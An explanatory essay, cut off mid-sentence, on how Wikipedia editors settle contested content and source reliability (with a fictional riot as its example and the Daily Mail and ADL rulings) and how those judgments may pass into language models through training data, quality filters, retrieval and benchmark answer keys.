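# What AI inherits from Wikipedia's editorial judgments on contested topics

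## How Wikipedia settles disputes, and what it would mean for AI to inherit the result

Wikipedia is a free online encyclopedia that volunteers write and edit. It has editions in more than 300 languages, and readers view its articles over 15 billion times a month. It is also raw material for artificial intelligence. Johnson, Liou and colleagues (2025), in *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia*, describe its text as a near-ubiquitous source of training data for commercial large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. (Four of the five authors work for the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts the site.)

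Many articles cover subjects on which people disagree, so Wikipedia's volunteer editors have to decide which newspapers to trust, whether to call an event a riot or a protest, and how much space to give a minority view. If language models pick up those decisions, the decisions reach people who never open Wikipedia and don't know that anyone argued over them. It is hard to tell whether models do pick them up, because a model can agree with Wikipedia without having learned anything from it.

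### The rules on content

Each language edition sets its own rules. The English edition's are the best studied, and the core one is the neutral point of view. It requires editors to represent the significant views that reliable sources have published, fairly and in proportion. The name is slightly misleading, because editors don't have to find a midpoint between two camps or work out who is right. Johnson and colleagues describe the aim as an impartial summary rather than impartial content. If the published sources are harsh about a politician, a neutral article may well be harsh too.

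A companion rule, Wikipedia's verifiability policy, requires that readers be able to check every claim against a published source. An editor who is certain that something is true still can't add it until a reliable source has published it. Whoever adds or restores a claim must cite a source. Editors may still leave out a true, well-sourced fact if they agree that it doesn't improve the article.

A reliable source is, roughly, one with a reputation for checking facts. Peer-reviewed research, university textbooks and reputable newspapers usually qualify, and personal blogs and social media posts mostly don't. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's founder, told Lawfare in a podcast interview that editors also look at how a publication responds to its mistakes. A biased source can still be reliable. A government press office, for example, gives one side of a story but is an excellent source for the government's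 position. Editors judge sources case by case, but they also keep a table of past verdicts on the ones they argue about most, called the perennial sources list.

Wikipedia's due weight rule gives each view space in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources, regardless of its popularity among the public or editors. The article on the Earth leaves out modern flat-Earth belief for this reason. Because editors measure prominence only across the sources they accept, rejecting a newspaper can shift the balance of views in every article on a topic that newspaper covered.

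Finally, editors can state a claim in Wikipedia's voice, which means as plain fact, or attribute it to whoever holds it ("John Smith argues that..."). They should attribute seriously contested claims but state uncontested ones as fact, because a phrase like "scientists believe that the Earth is round" makes a settled matter look open.

### One sentence, from first edit to arbitration

Suppose Wikipedia has an article about a riot in the town of Port Ellery, where a dockworkers' march in 2014 ended in fires and three deaths. (The town, riot and editors in this example are fictional.) A police inquiry blamed the strikers, their union blamed a police charge, and newspapers were divided. An editor called Quayside adds the sentence "Striking dockworkers started the riot" and cites a newspaper.

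Anybody can edit most Wikipedia pages, with or without an account and without prior approval. Under Wikipedia's consensus policy, an edit is presumed to have consensus until someone disputes or undoes it. An edit could therefore stand for years just because nobody who would object has seen it.

Another editor, Tern88, reverts (undoes) the edit and leaves a note that the sources disagree. Under the policy, Quayside should now try a compromise, perhaps "A police inquiry found that striking dockworkers started the riot; their union blamed a police charge." Many disputes end there. Quayside instead restores the original edit, Tern88 removes it again, and the two are now close to an edit war. Repeated reverting is against the rules even when both sides politely explain each revert. The main exceptions are for reverting vandalism and certain policy violations, such as badly sourced claims about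 living people.

The argument moves to the talk page, the discussion page attached to every article, where any editor can join. Editors weigh arguments by how well sources and policy support them, so in principle one editor with good sources can prevail over five without them, and "I just like it" doesn't count as an argument. Quayside wants the disputed sentence in, so Quayside has to win agreement for it.

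If discussion fails, editors can bring in outsiders. When only two editors disagree, a neutral third can offer a nonbinding opinion. For simple disputes among larger groups, volunteers moderate discussions on a dispute resolution noticeboard, but 2,134 of its 2,520 cases up to mid-2020 closed without a result. Editors can also open a request for comment, a more formal discussion of a neutrally worded question. Wikipedia advertises these requests to uninvolved editors, and they typically run for 30 days.

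According to Wikipedia's requests for comment FAQ, most of these discussions end without a formal closing summary because the participants can all see the result. Editors are bound by the consensus a discussion reveals, not by the request itself. Where the result is unclear, an editor known as a closer reads the discussion and judges what the consensus was. This takes discretion, since the closer weighs arguments rather than counting votes. Suppose fourteen editors back Quayside's flat statement and nine want attribution. If the nine list the newspapers on each side, while most of the fourteen merely say that the union is lying, a closer could find for the nine. Closers can turn to Wikipedia's essay on closing discussions for advice on why some arguments are stronger than others, but the essay holds only its writers' opinions, and the community has not adopted it as a rule.

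The closer could also find no consensus. The article then usually stays as it was before the disputed change, so Quayside's sentence stays out. If the sentence had already been in the article for six years when Tern88 first objected, the same default would normally have kept it in, even after the same discussion with the same split. Editors often remove contentious material about living people regardless.

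Meanwhile, new accounts have turned up and the reverting has started again, so an administrator can now step in. Administrators are experienced editors whom the community has given extra powers, such as blocking accounts and locking pages, but they have no authority to rule on what an article should say. Wikipedia's protection policy gives them several kinds of lock. Semi-protection shuts out unregistered editors and accounts with less than four days or ten edits. Extended confirmed protection, which covers about 17,000 pages, raises those thresholds to 30 days and 500 edits. Full protection lets only administrators edit. Administrators may not use the lighter locks to favour established editors over newcomers in a legitimate content dispute, so full protection is the natural choice for Port Ellery.

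An administrator who locks a disputed article can freeze the current text or an older, stable version, and neither choice is an official endorsement. During the lock, editors propose changes on the talk page, and administrators make only those that are uncontroversial or have clear consensus. Readers still see the frozen wording, and any program that copies the page then will collect it too.

The last resort is the Arbitration Committee, a panel of volunteers elected by other editors. Wikipedia's arbitration policy, which the community ratified in 2011, makes the committee the final, binding decision-maker primarily for serious disputes about conduct. It does not settle questions of content, such as who started a riot. Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee party guide, written for editors facing a case, explains that arbitrators are not subject experts and that they look at behaviour even when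 the misbehaviour concerns content. In the guide's example, the committee can punish an editor for lying about what a source says.

Suppose Tern88 alleges that Quayside's newspaper article never said what Quayside cited it for. Someone files a request, and the arbitrators vote on whether to hear it. If they accept, editors submit evidence, mostly links to particular edits, and may suggest how the committee should rule. The arbitrators then vote separately on each principle, each finding of fact and each remedy, which can range from a reminder to a ban from the topic or the whole site. If they ban Quayside from the topic, the sentence goes back to the talk page with one fewer person arguing for it, so a ruling on conduct can change the article even though nobody ruled on its content.

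Nobody in this procedure is responsible for establishing who started the riot. Neither is the Wikimedia Foundation, which can override editors but acts on articles only in rare legal or safety cases. Readers can tell little from the finished page about how its wording was decided. A sentence stated as fact may come from a month of argument among forty people, a default applied after a deadlock, or a single edit that nobody questioned.

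### What counts as inheritance

Such a sentence can get into a chatbot's answer by two main routes. One is pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. Developers run large amounts of text through the model, which predicts each next word, and after each attempt the training program slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right word more likely. The finished model has a changed tendency to produce some words after others, but no file of articles to consult. The other route is retrieval, in which software fetches documents when a user asks a question, often through a web search, and adds them to the model's input. If editors reword the sentence tonight, a retrieval system may supply the new version tomorrow, while a model that learned the old version in pretraining keeps it until developers train it again.

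A model inherits a judgment from Wikipedia when the judgment appears in its answer because it appeared in Wikipedia, and a different article would have led to a different answer. Suppose two worlds are identical except that an article in one states "Striking dockworkers started the riot", while in the other it attributes that claim to the police inquiry. Developers build the same model in both worlds and ask it who started the riot. If the answers differ, the model has inherited the judgment. A close match between answer and article isn't enough on its own. Because models vary their answers from one try to the next, the difference will often be one of frequency. If a model flatly blames the dockworkers in 80 of 100 tries in one world and 55 in the other, it has partly inherited the judgment.

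Inheritance is harder to judge in two cases. In the first, a journalist copies a sentence from Wikipedia, and a model is trained on the newspaper. The model inherits Wikipedia's judgment at second hand, because the journalist would have copied a different sentence if Wikipedia's editors had decided differently. (Editors know about this loop, and Wikipedia's verifiability policy forbids them to cite publications that rely on Wikipedia.) In the second, forty newspapers make the same claim as the article, so changing the article alone may not change the model's answer. If it doesn't, the model has not inherited the claim, even though the article was among the texts it learned from. That seems right, since the editors' decision made no difference to the answer.

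A match between a model and Wikipedia may instead have a common cause. If three national newspapers had all reported as fact that dockworkers started the riot, Wikipedia's editors would have cited them and written the same. A developer could then train a model on those newspapers but not on Wikipedia. The model and Wikipedia would agree, perhaps word for word, even though neither had influenced the other.

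Wikipedia's rules require editors to follow published sources, so an encyclopedia working as intended would agree with much of the press and scholarship that models train on anyway. We should therefore expect models to agree with Wikipedia even if they inherited nothing from it. Better evidence of inheritance comes from cases where editors did something the sources had not already done, such as choosing between newspapers that disagreed or settling on a phrase that few other people use.

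Evidence that a model has inherited something from Wikipedia comes in three grades. The weakest is resemblance, where the model's output matches Wikipedia's. Researchers can easily test for this by asking the model questions and comparing its answers with Wikipedia, but a match alone doesn't show whether the model inherited the answer or both drew on a common cause. A match is stronger evidence when Wikipedia and newspapers disagree and the model agrees with Wikipedia.

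Attribution goes further by tracing an output to a text. For pretraining, researchers estimate how much each document pushed the model towards a given answer. For retrieval, they can start from the list of pages the software fetched. Either way, attribution can show that the Port Ellery article contributed to the answer. Because of the redundancy problem, it can't show that the answer would have been different without the article. The forty newspapers might have produced the same answer.

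Intervention means changing the text and seeing whether the output changes. It tests the definition directly because it actually carries out the comparison of two worlds. This is easy with retrieval, where a researcher can give the model the original article and then a copy with one sentence altered, asking the same question both times. With pretraining it is expensive, since someone has to train a model twice. Cheaper substitutes are to use a small model or to give an existing one some extra training on the altered text, but applying those results to the large commercial systems people use requires a further argument.

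### Errors, slants and defensible choices

Suppose an intervention shows that a model inherited something from the Port Ellery article. Whether that is a problem depends on what the model inherited, and both critics and defenders of Wikipedia tend to conflate different complaints here.

Factual errors are the simplest problem. If an article lists five deaths where every source lists three, anyone who checks the citations can fix it. An error is harder to fix when the article accurately repeats sources that are themselves wrong. The editors have then followed their rules, and an editor who knows better has to wait for a reliable source to publish the correction.

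Fact-checking can miss slant, because an article can be slanted even if every sentence in it is true. An article about a riot might spend four paragraphs on the looting and half a line on the police charge, though its sources treat both at similar length. Or it might say "mob" where its sources say "crowd". Johnson and colleagues note that most quantitative research measures only tone, such as this choice of words, because balance is much harder to assess, since it requires knowing what an article left out. Coverage of a whole topic can also be slanted if editors write articles about one side's riots but not the other's. In the research on American politics that the paper reviews, slant across the topic came largely from such missing articles and much less from the wording of existing ones.

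Calling something slanted also requires a baseline, and the same paper warns that no neutral body of knowledge exists to serve as one. A reader who compares the Port Ellery article with the sources it cites can find it proportionate, while an equally honest reader who compares it with everything in print, including newspapers that editors reject, can find it lopsided. Johnson and colleagues ask researchers to separate bias that was already in the press from bias that editors add by selecting sources. This distinction also matters for AI, because a slant throughout the press would probably reach models even if Wikipedia did not exist.

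Some editorial choices are neither errors nor slants. The Port Ellery article needs a single title, and reliable sources divide about evenly between "Port Ellery riot" and "Port Ellery unrest". Informed people will object to either. The discussion settled only which name goes at the top of the page, so it is an overstatement to call the winning title false or to say the discussion proved it correct. The article can at least mention the other name further down, but a chatbot that has inherited the title and answers in one line probably won't mention it.

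## How Wikipedia enters AI systems: training text, web filters, live lookup and answer keys

The Port Ellery article could reach a chatbot through pretraining or retrieval, either of which can pass on the article's wording. Less visibly, developers have also used Wikipedia to decide which other web pages go into the training data, and they use it to mark models' answers right or wrong. Filtering pages this way passes on at most a preference for certain kinds of page, while an answer key drawn from Wikipedia can pass on a conclusion without the reasons for it.

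### Training text

Developers assemble pretraining data from several sources and choose how much of each to use. English Wikipedia contains a few billion tokens (words or pieces of words), while the usable web contains trillions, so Wikipedia would be a tiny fraction of the data if developers simply pooled everything. Some developers have therefore upweighted it, meaning they show it to the model more often than its size would warrant.

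The classic example is GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). Its training data included 3 billion tokens of English Wikipedia and 410 billion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Training made about 3.4 passes through Wikipedia but only 0.44 through Common Crawl, so each Wikipedia token was used nearly eight times as often, on average. Wikipedia made up 0.6% of the text OpenAI had collected but about 3% of the text used in training. Repetition makes a model more likely to memorise its data, and OpenAI accepted a little memorisation in exchange for better text.

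Meta also gave Wikipedia extra weight, though less strongly, when training its first LLaMA model. In *LLaMA*, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) report that Wikipedia made up 4.5% of the training mixture and was used 2.45 times during training, against 1.10 times for the main batch of web pages. They used 20 language editions and removed the formatting and the links that a human reader could follow, so the model learned from the articles' sentences.

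By contrast, Wikipedia makes up very little of the newest openly documented mixtures. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a model from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that publishes its training data. Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks supplied 2.5 billion of the model's 5.9 trillion pretraining tokens, or 0.04%. The developers used only about two-thirds of the encyclopedic text they had, but allowed the best-scoring web pages to be repeated up to seven times. *SwaFlow* (2026), a study that trained another kind of language model on the same data, counted the tokens by a different method and also found 0.04%.

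Wikipedia's share fell from 3% to 0.04% partly because Olmo 3 trained on nearly twenty times as many tokens as GPT-3, and Wikipedia has not grown in proportion. The rest of the fall came from no longer repeating Wikipedia's text during training, which cut the number of passes over it to a fifth.

Wikipedia still makes up a large share of the training text for small research models, because its few billion tokens are a bigger fraction of a small collection. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) used a 60-billion-token mixture that was 6.0% Wikipedia and 7.4% "Wikiref", apparently web pages that Wikipedia cites. This is a problem for anyone who wants to study inheritance cheaply, because a small model trained on 150 times the share of Wikipedia may well inherit things that a large one would not.

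The 0.04% figure understates Wikipedia's part in Olmo 3. Some of the web pages in the mixture will have copied or quoted Wikipedia. The developers also followed pretraining with a shorter stage, called midtraining, on 100 billion tokens of more carefully chosen text. For this stage, they had another language model, Qwen2.5, write questions and answers about Wikipedia passages. These made up 3% of midtraining, or 3 billion tokens, which is more tokens than the original articles contributed to pretraining.

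Rewriting can turn one Wikipedia article into far more training text than the original contained. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues trained a model called Soofi S in Munich in the spring of 2026 and describe its data in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026). Academic and wiki text together made up 8.0% of the first training stage and 6.4% of the next. The model also trained five times on a collection that included Wikipedia-style rewrites of encyclopedic material. It trained on the German part of SYNTH as well, a data set of nearly 80 million samples generated from 58,698 Wikipedia and Wikibooks articles. SYNTH contains an average of more than 1,300 samples, or roughly 700,000 words, per article.

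If the Port Ellery article were one of those 58,698, its flat sentence about the dockworkers could turn up in hundreds of paraphrases. Rewriting could also change the editors' judgment. An article that states "a police inquiry found that striking dockworkers started the riot" might produce a question whose answer is just "striking dockworkers". The training data would then present as fact a claim that the editors had attributed to the inquiry. How often this happens is an open question, but because of such rewriting, a count of original Wikipedia tokens is a poor guide to how much Wikipedia a model has absorbed, or in what form.

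Some evidence suggests that Wikipedia's contents affect which facts a model can recall. *Polyglot or Not?* (2023) tested LLaMA's recall of facts in different languages, then sampled articles from those languages' Wikipedias. LLaMA did better in languages whose articles mentioned more of the tested subjects on average, with a correlation of 0.78. This strong correlation doesn't show that Wikipedia was the cause, because a language with a rich Wikipedia usually has plenty of books and newspapers online too, and LLaMA could have learned the same facts from those.

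Nobody outside the companies can do these calculations for the most widely used chatbots. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers, makers of proprietary models usually share basic information, such as the date when data collection stopped, the number of tokens or the main sources. A list of main sources doesn't show how many times a model was trained on each one.

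Models that anyone can download are not much better documented. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) audited 41 releases, 27 of which provided the finished model but limited access to its data and code. None of the 27 met the audit's standard for disclosing the kinds of sources in the training data. Meta's report on the first LLaMA gave a percentage for each named source, but its later reports did not. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that ChatGPT or Claude was trained on Wikipedia at the same rate as Olmo 3 or GPT-3.

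### Filters that choose other web pages

Most of a model's training text comes from the open web, but developers discard most of the web pages available to them. Olmo 3's developers started with 253 billion web documents and trained on about 3 billion, after removing duplicates, spam and pages that scored badly on a quality filter. The standard behind such a filter has a lot of influence on which pages remain, and LLaMA's was based partly on Wikipedia's footnotes.

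Touvron and colleagues collected web pages that Wikipedia articles cited as references, to use as examples of good pages, and a random sample of other web pages. They trained a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart. This is a simple program that gives each feature of a page a positive or negative weight and adds up the weights. They then ran the classifier over their Common Crawl pages and discarded every page it didn't classify as a reference. The remaining pages made up 67% of LLaMA's training data, compared with 4.5% for Wikipedia itself.

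This gives Wikipedia's editors a possible influence over text they have never seen. Suppose they decide that a newspaper is unreliable and remove thousands of citations to it. The next developer to build a filter this way will have fewer of that newspaper's pages among the good examples. The classifier will then give slightly lower scores to pages written in a similar style, and some of them will drop out of the training data, possibly including gardening pages on sites that no Wikipedia editor has discussed.

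Any one ruling probably has little effect. A single newspaper accounts for a small share of Wikipedia's citations, and its reports use much the same vocabulary as its competitors'. Classifiers of this kind, at least as researchers have rebuilt them, score a page using its words, without the publisher's name. Articles from a newspaper that editors had rejected could therefore still pass the filter if they read like articles from newspapers that editors accept.

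In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) came closest to measuring how Wikipedia's citations affect a filter. They rebuilt several developers' filters and ran them on pages from 10.3 million websites whose owners had described themselves on an "about" page. Four of the filters differed only in their examples of good text, so any difference in their results came from that choice. When only the top-scoring tenth of all pages was kept, the filter trained on pages cited by Wikipedia kept 28% of the pages from news and media sites, its highest share for any topic. The filter trained on Wikipedia's own articles kept its highest share from universities and research (26%), and news was not among its top five topics.

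When the researchers used the references filter to discard the lowest-scoring tenth of pages, it also removed 21% of blog pages, the highest share for any topic. This fits Wikipedia's preference for newspapers over personal blogs. The test was also an intervention, since the researchers replaced Wikipedia's text with Wikipedia's citations as the filter's examples and different pages got through. But replacing the entire set of examples is a much bigger change than removing one newspaper, and the researchers sorted pages by topic, occupation and region, not by which side of a dispute they took.

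Nobody seems to have taken that further step. Researchers would need to train one filter on Wikipedia's citations from before a ruling and another on those from after it, then test both on pages about a disputed topic, labelled by the side they take. That would be affordable, but to show inheritance they would also have to train a language model on the pages each filter keeps and look for a small difference in the two models' answers. Training those models would be expensive. Researchers also can't run the test on filters that companies keep private.

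One older result suggests that judgments about reliability get lost in this process. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt GPT-3's filter, which used Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit as examples of good text. They scored about 17,600 articles from news outlets rated high or low for factual accuracy and found no significant difference between the two groups. Subject matter made a much bigger difference. Among opinion pieces in American high school newspapers, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 percentage points higher than those about food. Papers from wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas also scored somewhat higher.

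So GPT-3's filter was measuring topic and style, and an unreliable outlet can imitate both. This may not apply fully to LLaMA's filter, because Wikipedia's editors choose references partly for their reliability, while Reddit's users don't choose links that way. Still, both filters select pages that resemble their examples, so either can let through a fabricated news report that looks like an accurate one.

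Both filters are also dated. Olmo 3's developers took their good examples mostly from chatbot conversations and question-and-answer collections, and included no set of Wikipedia articles or references. Another common method, used for FineWeb-Edu, is to have a large language model grade sample pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then train a much smaller model to imitate the grades. Developers typically keep pages that score at least 3.

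These newer filters favor pages that read like Wikipedia, even though it is not their official standard. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) used a language model to reword 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia articles while keeping their information. The mean FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and scores from two similar Nvidia filters rose more, from about 1.2 to 1.6. At FineWeb-Edu's usual threshold of 3, about 6% of the pages passed only after rewording, according to the paper's main text, or 7% according to its abstract. Scores rose in all 26 subject areas tested.

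They also asked master's students to grade 100 of the pages whose scores had changed most. The students' grades averaged 0.77 points lower than those of a large language model following the same instructions, so the generous grading seems to start with the large model and not only with the small model trained to imitate it. It's less clear that Wikipedia's style in particular raised the scores. The researchers compared each rewrite only with the original page, and many web pages are messy. A rewrite in the style of a textbook or a decent newspaper might have raised scores just as much.

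For contested topics, this suggests that filters don't spread Wikipedia's verdicts. A page that rejected everything in the Port Ellery article could improve its chances of entering the training data by using a calm, encyclopedic tone.

### Looking Wikipedia up while answering

A Wikipedia editorial decision affects a model's answer through retrieval only if the search finds the article, the extract the software gives the model includes the relevant passage, and the model bases its answer on that passage rather than on other pages or what it learned in pretraining.

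The choice of extract can matter a lot. If the Port Ellery article mentions the rival name "unrest" only in its fifth paragraph, a model given just the opening won't receive that name.

One way to gauge this route is to count how often chatbots cite Wikipedia, though the result depends on what is counted. If 100 answers have eight links each, and 40 of them include a single link to Wikipedia, then Wikipedia appears in 40% of the answers and accounts for 5% of the links. Either number could be reported as its citation share. The result also depends on the questions asked. Marketing firms that sell advice on getting brands into AI answers have good reason to study questions about products, but a count based on running shoes is little help in predicting how often chatbots cite Wikipedia on riots or politicians. Any count also goes out of date when a company changes its model or its search engine.

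Even a perfect count would show only which sources a chatbot cites. A chatbot might cite Wikipedia for the date of the riot but take its account of who was to blame from a newspaper. It might also repeat Wikipedia's wording while linking to a news site that had copied it. Only an experiment that changed the editors' wording could show whether that wording affected the chatbot's answer.

### Wikipedia as the answer key

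Developers test models on questions with known answers, and in several standard tests the answers come from Wikipedia. Natural Questions pairs real Google searches with answers that annotators found in Wikipedia articles. SQuAD consists of questions about Wikipedia passages. TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, has a Wikipedia section that OpenAI used to test GPT-3, which scored 71.2% when given some examples first. GPT-3 was therefore both trained and tested on Wikipedia. OpenAI skipped four other Wikipedia-related tests because the training data contained all of their text.

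These tests can penalise caution on a disputed question. Touvron and colleagues scored LLaMA on Natural Questions and TriviaQA by exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if it matches an accepted answer. If a test included the question "Who started the Port Ellery riot?" and its answer key listed "striking dockworkers", a model that blamed only the dockworkers would get full marks, while one that reported both the inquiry's finding and the union's would score zero.

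FActScore, a test from 2023, scores longer answers by splitting a model-written biography into short claims and calculating the percentage that Wikipedia supports. The score therefore rewards agreement with Wikipedia's article, whatever its editors decided. Suppose the same method is used to score answers about the riot, and the article blames the dockworkers in Wikipedia's voice and leaves out the union's account. An answer that includes the union's account would lose points for an unsupported claim, even if the claim is accurate and a national newspaper reported it. If the editors had instead presented the blame as the inquiry's finding, an answer that stated it as fact could lose points.

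Such a score matters more when developers use it for training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a program scores them, and the training process makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the score is the share of an answer's claims that Wikipedia supports, enough training could lead the model to adopt an article's verdict, even if the model was never given the article's text.

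Tests also affect models indirectly, because developers use the results to choose training data. Olmo 3's developers trained many small models on different mixtures and used their test scores to set the final proportions. They tested candidate data sets for midtraining in a similar way. One set, made up of questions and answers that Qwen2.5 wrote from Wikipedia passages, raised scores on one group of tests by nearly two points, mostly through reading comprehension tests such as SQuAD, which is built on Wikipedia. That set went into the final mixture, so a Wikipedia-based test helped bring more Wikipedia-derived text into the model.

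Answer keys drawn from Wikipedia probably have limited influence on how models treat contested topics. Quiz questions mostly ask for names, dates and places that nobody disputes. Reading tests ask what a passage states, which a model can report without treating it as true. The main risk arises when a developer grades open-ended answers about politics or history against Wikipedia alone, because the model then loses points for mentioning a reliable source that the editors left out.

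### How soon an edit arrives

Only retrieval can carry an edit into a chatbot's answers within hours. Software that opens the live page gets the new wording as soon as an editor saves it, while software that uses a search engine's stored copy gets it only after the search engine visits the page again. Errors can appear in answers just as quickly, but they also disappear quickly once editors correct them. A false claim that stays on the page for 40 minutes can mislead people who ask during that time, and perhaps some who ask soon afterward if a search engine stored it.

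With training text, the delay depends on how often developers take a new copy of Wikipedia, which varies widely. *ufakzeka-1* (2026) describes a small Turkish model whose last training stage included the August 2026 copy of Turkish Wikipedia. The paper appeared only weeks later, in September. The model's three training runs cost about $66, which makes frequent updates easy. Olmo 3's developers published their report in December 2025, but its copy of Wikipedia dated from March 2023, even though its web pages ran to the end of 2024. *SwaFlow* reused the same data, so researchers were still publishing models trained on the March 2023 text in November 2026.

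The date a Wikipedia article is copied into a training data set matters more than it should. If two editors were reverting each other's changes at the time, the data set keeps whichever version was live when the copy was made, and new models can be trained on that version for years after the editors have settled the dispute.

A ruling on sources takes at least as long to affect a model through a filter, because developers must first rebuild the filter with newer citations and then train a model on the pages it selects. Answer keys can be slower still to change, since a published test normally keeps its original answers. SQuAD dates from 2016, and Olmo 3's developers were still using it in 2025. A grading program that looks up the current article will reflect an edit at once, but the model's behavior changes only when developers next train it on those grades.

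## The Daily Mail and the Anti-Defamation League: rulings on which sources count

Wikipedia's editors can change thousands of articles by rejecting one newspaper as a source. The two best-known rulings on sources concern the Daily Mail, a conservative British tabloid, and the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American Jewish organization that campaigns against antisemitism. Neither ruling was quite a ban, though headlines described both that way.

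### The perennial sources list

Editors argue over sources on a public page, the reliable sources noticeboard. The perennial sources list, which dates from 2018, sorts the results into five ratings.

| Rating | What it means for an editor | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable | Fine to cite for facts in its field | Associated Press, BBC, The Wall Street Journal |
| No consensus | Decide case by case | China Daily, National Review |
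| Generally unreliable | Normally avoid, and never use for claims about living people | The Federalist, Daily Kos |
| Deprecated | Don't use for facts, though it may be quoted on itself | Daily Mail, RT, Occupy Democrats |
| Blacklisted | The software rejects links to it | Breitbart News, Natural News |

Blacklisting is mainly a defense against spam. According to Wikipedia's deprecated sources page, an editor can still save a link to a deprecated source, though the software may show a warning first. If the editor has no account, the software may undo the edit automatically.

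Some ratings cover only part of what an outlet publishes. For example, editors rate older articles from the technology site CNET as generally reliable, but those from November 2022 onward as generally unreliable, because CNET began publishing error-filled articles written by an AI tool that month.

To get a formal ruling, an editor opens a request for comment, often with four standard options. In 2021, editors on Wikipedia's reliable sources noticeboard considered whether The Canary, a British left-wing news site, was generally reliable, unclear, generally unreliable, or a publisher of fabrications that they should deprecate. They chose generally unreliable. Anyone can reopen the question, but the new page patrol source guide says that challenges to a listed rating are much less likely to succeed than challenges to one based on a single discussion. Even so, editors' rating of Fox News went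 from generally reliable in 2010 to generally unreliable on politics and science by June 2024.

Wikipedia's perennial sources list, *Reliable sources/Perennial sources*, is not a policy, and it carries a notice that it only summarizes past discussions and that context matters a great deal. Editors list only the sources they have argued about, so almost every source is missing, and a newspaper's absence doesn't indicate whether it is good or bad.

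The most recent counts by researchers are from spring 2023. D'Ignazi, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Agnostic Modeling of Source Reliability on Wikipedia*, found 1,193 web domains on the list that March, of which 184 were rated generally reliable and 569 were blacklisted. The number of domains overstates the number of publishers, because one company that runs content farms accounts for more than 40 of them. Editors have made more rulings since then, including one against the German tabloid Bild in 2025. The list is short, but about 23% of English Wikipedia's articles cited at least one source on it in 2023.

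### The Daily Mail, 2017

In January 2017 an editor with the username Hillbillyholiday opened a request for comment on whether Wikipedia should prohibit the Daily Mail as a source. *Wikipedia ban condemned by Daily Mail* (Mayhew, 2017) describes the proposal as just short of blacklisting. Editors could still cite the Mail if they showed a need to use it instead of another source.

The discussion lasted about a month. Mayhew reported that 58 of 84 editors supported the proposal, while The Outline's *Wikipedia's method for sorting out "good" and "bad" sources is a mess* counted 77 participants, two-thirds of them in favor. The totals probably differ because editors comment instead of casting ballots, and some comments are hard to classify.

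Supporters accused the Mail of poor fact-checking, sensationalism and fabrication, and linked to examples. The paper had once reported the wrong verdict in the Amanda Knox murder trial, with invented quotes and description. One editor, quoted in The Wikipedian's *What's the Truth, What's the Use*, argued that Wikipedia would lose nothing by never citing the Mail, because a story that only the Mail reported probably hadn't happened.

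Opponents replied that the Mail was reliable on some subjects, that it might have been better in the past, and that many equally bad sources faced no such rule. One thought the problem was editors who didn't know which sources suited which claims. The closers, an editor and four co-signing administrators, answered these points in their summary, which BetaNews' *Wikipedia bans use of Daily Mail as a source* reproduced. They wrote that where the Mail was reliable, better sources should exist too. They accepted the point about the Mail's past but expected it to come up rarely, and they ruled the comparison with other papers outside the scope of the discussion.

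Wikipedia editors ruled that the Daily Mail was "generally unreliable" and should generally not be cited, "especially when other more reliable sources exist". They also asked for a software warning and encouraged volunteers to review existing citations of the paper.

The Mail called the decision a politically motivated attempt to stifle the free press. It pointed out that in the previous year the Mail and its website had published more than half a million stories, while Britain's press regulator had upheld only two complaints of inaccuracy against each. The Times, a rival newspaper, suspected that Wikipedia's editors objected more to the Mail's opinions than to its errors.

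Neither side had measured how often the Mail got things wrong. Upheld complaints are a poor guide, because most errors never lead to a formal ruling. A list of bad stories is not much better, because the publisher produces half a million stories a year and anyone could compile such a list for any large newspaper. The examples did show that the Mail had sometimes made things up. That would be enough for an editor who thinks invented quotes disqualify a newspaper however rare they are, but it wouldn't help an editor who wants to know whether the Mail is worse than its competitors.

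A ruling against a source can also delay a true claim, which counts against the argument that true stories always turn up elsewhere. The National Enquirer, an American tabloid, reported an affair by the presidential candidate John Edwards before any other outlet had confirmed it. The report turned out to be right, but until other outlets confirmed it, Wikipedia's editors argued over whether to mention it.

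The ruling had little effect at first. Wikipedia then had some 12,000 links to the Mail, according to Nieman Lab, and nobody removed them right away. Later in 2017, the software warning still didn't exist, and one editor told The Outline that he had cited the Mail the previous week because no other source covered his subject. Enforcement later became stricter. Editors reaffirmed the decision in 2018, around the time they began using the word "deprecated", and in 2020 they deprecated the Mail's sister paper, The Mail on Sunday. The Daily Mail was still deprecated in autumn 2026.

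Slate's *Wikipedia's Daily Mail Ban Is a Welcome Rebuke to Terrible Journalism* (2017) supported the ban but raised a concern about the precedent: "Bans are binary, whereas journalistic credibility lies on a spectrum." Editors later addressed part of this objection by giving a source different ratings for different topics, as they did with the ADL.

### The Anti-Defamation League, 2024

Until 2024, Wikipedia editors rated the ADL generally reliable. That April, after an earlier thread had questioned the rating, an editor opened a three-part request for comment about the ADL's reliability on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, on antisemitism, and in its database of hate symbols. About 120 editors took part over two months.

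Critics argued that the ADL acted as an advocate for Israel and let that affect its factual claims. They cited its decision to count certain pro-Palestinian protests as antisemitic incidents, statements by its chief executive, Jonathan Greenblatt, that its own staff had criticized, and its use of a definition of antisemitism that some scholars and activists consider too broad. Some editors defended the ADL in every context. They noted that it had long been a leading American authority on antisemitism and that Wikipedia's rules allow biased sources. Editors rate Amnesty International, also an advocacy group, generally reliable.

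The closers reached different verdicts on different topics. The entries in Wikipedia's perennial sources list as of June 2025, which apparently still stood in autumn 2026, are as follows:

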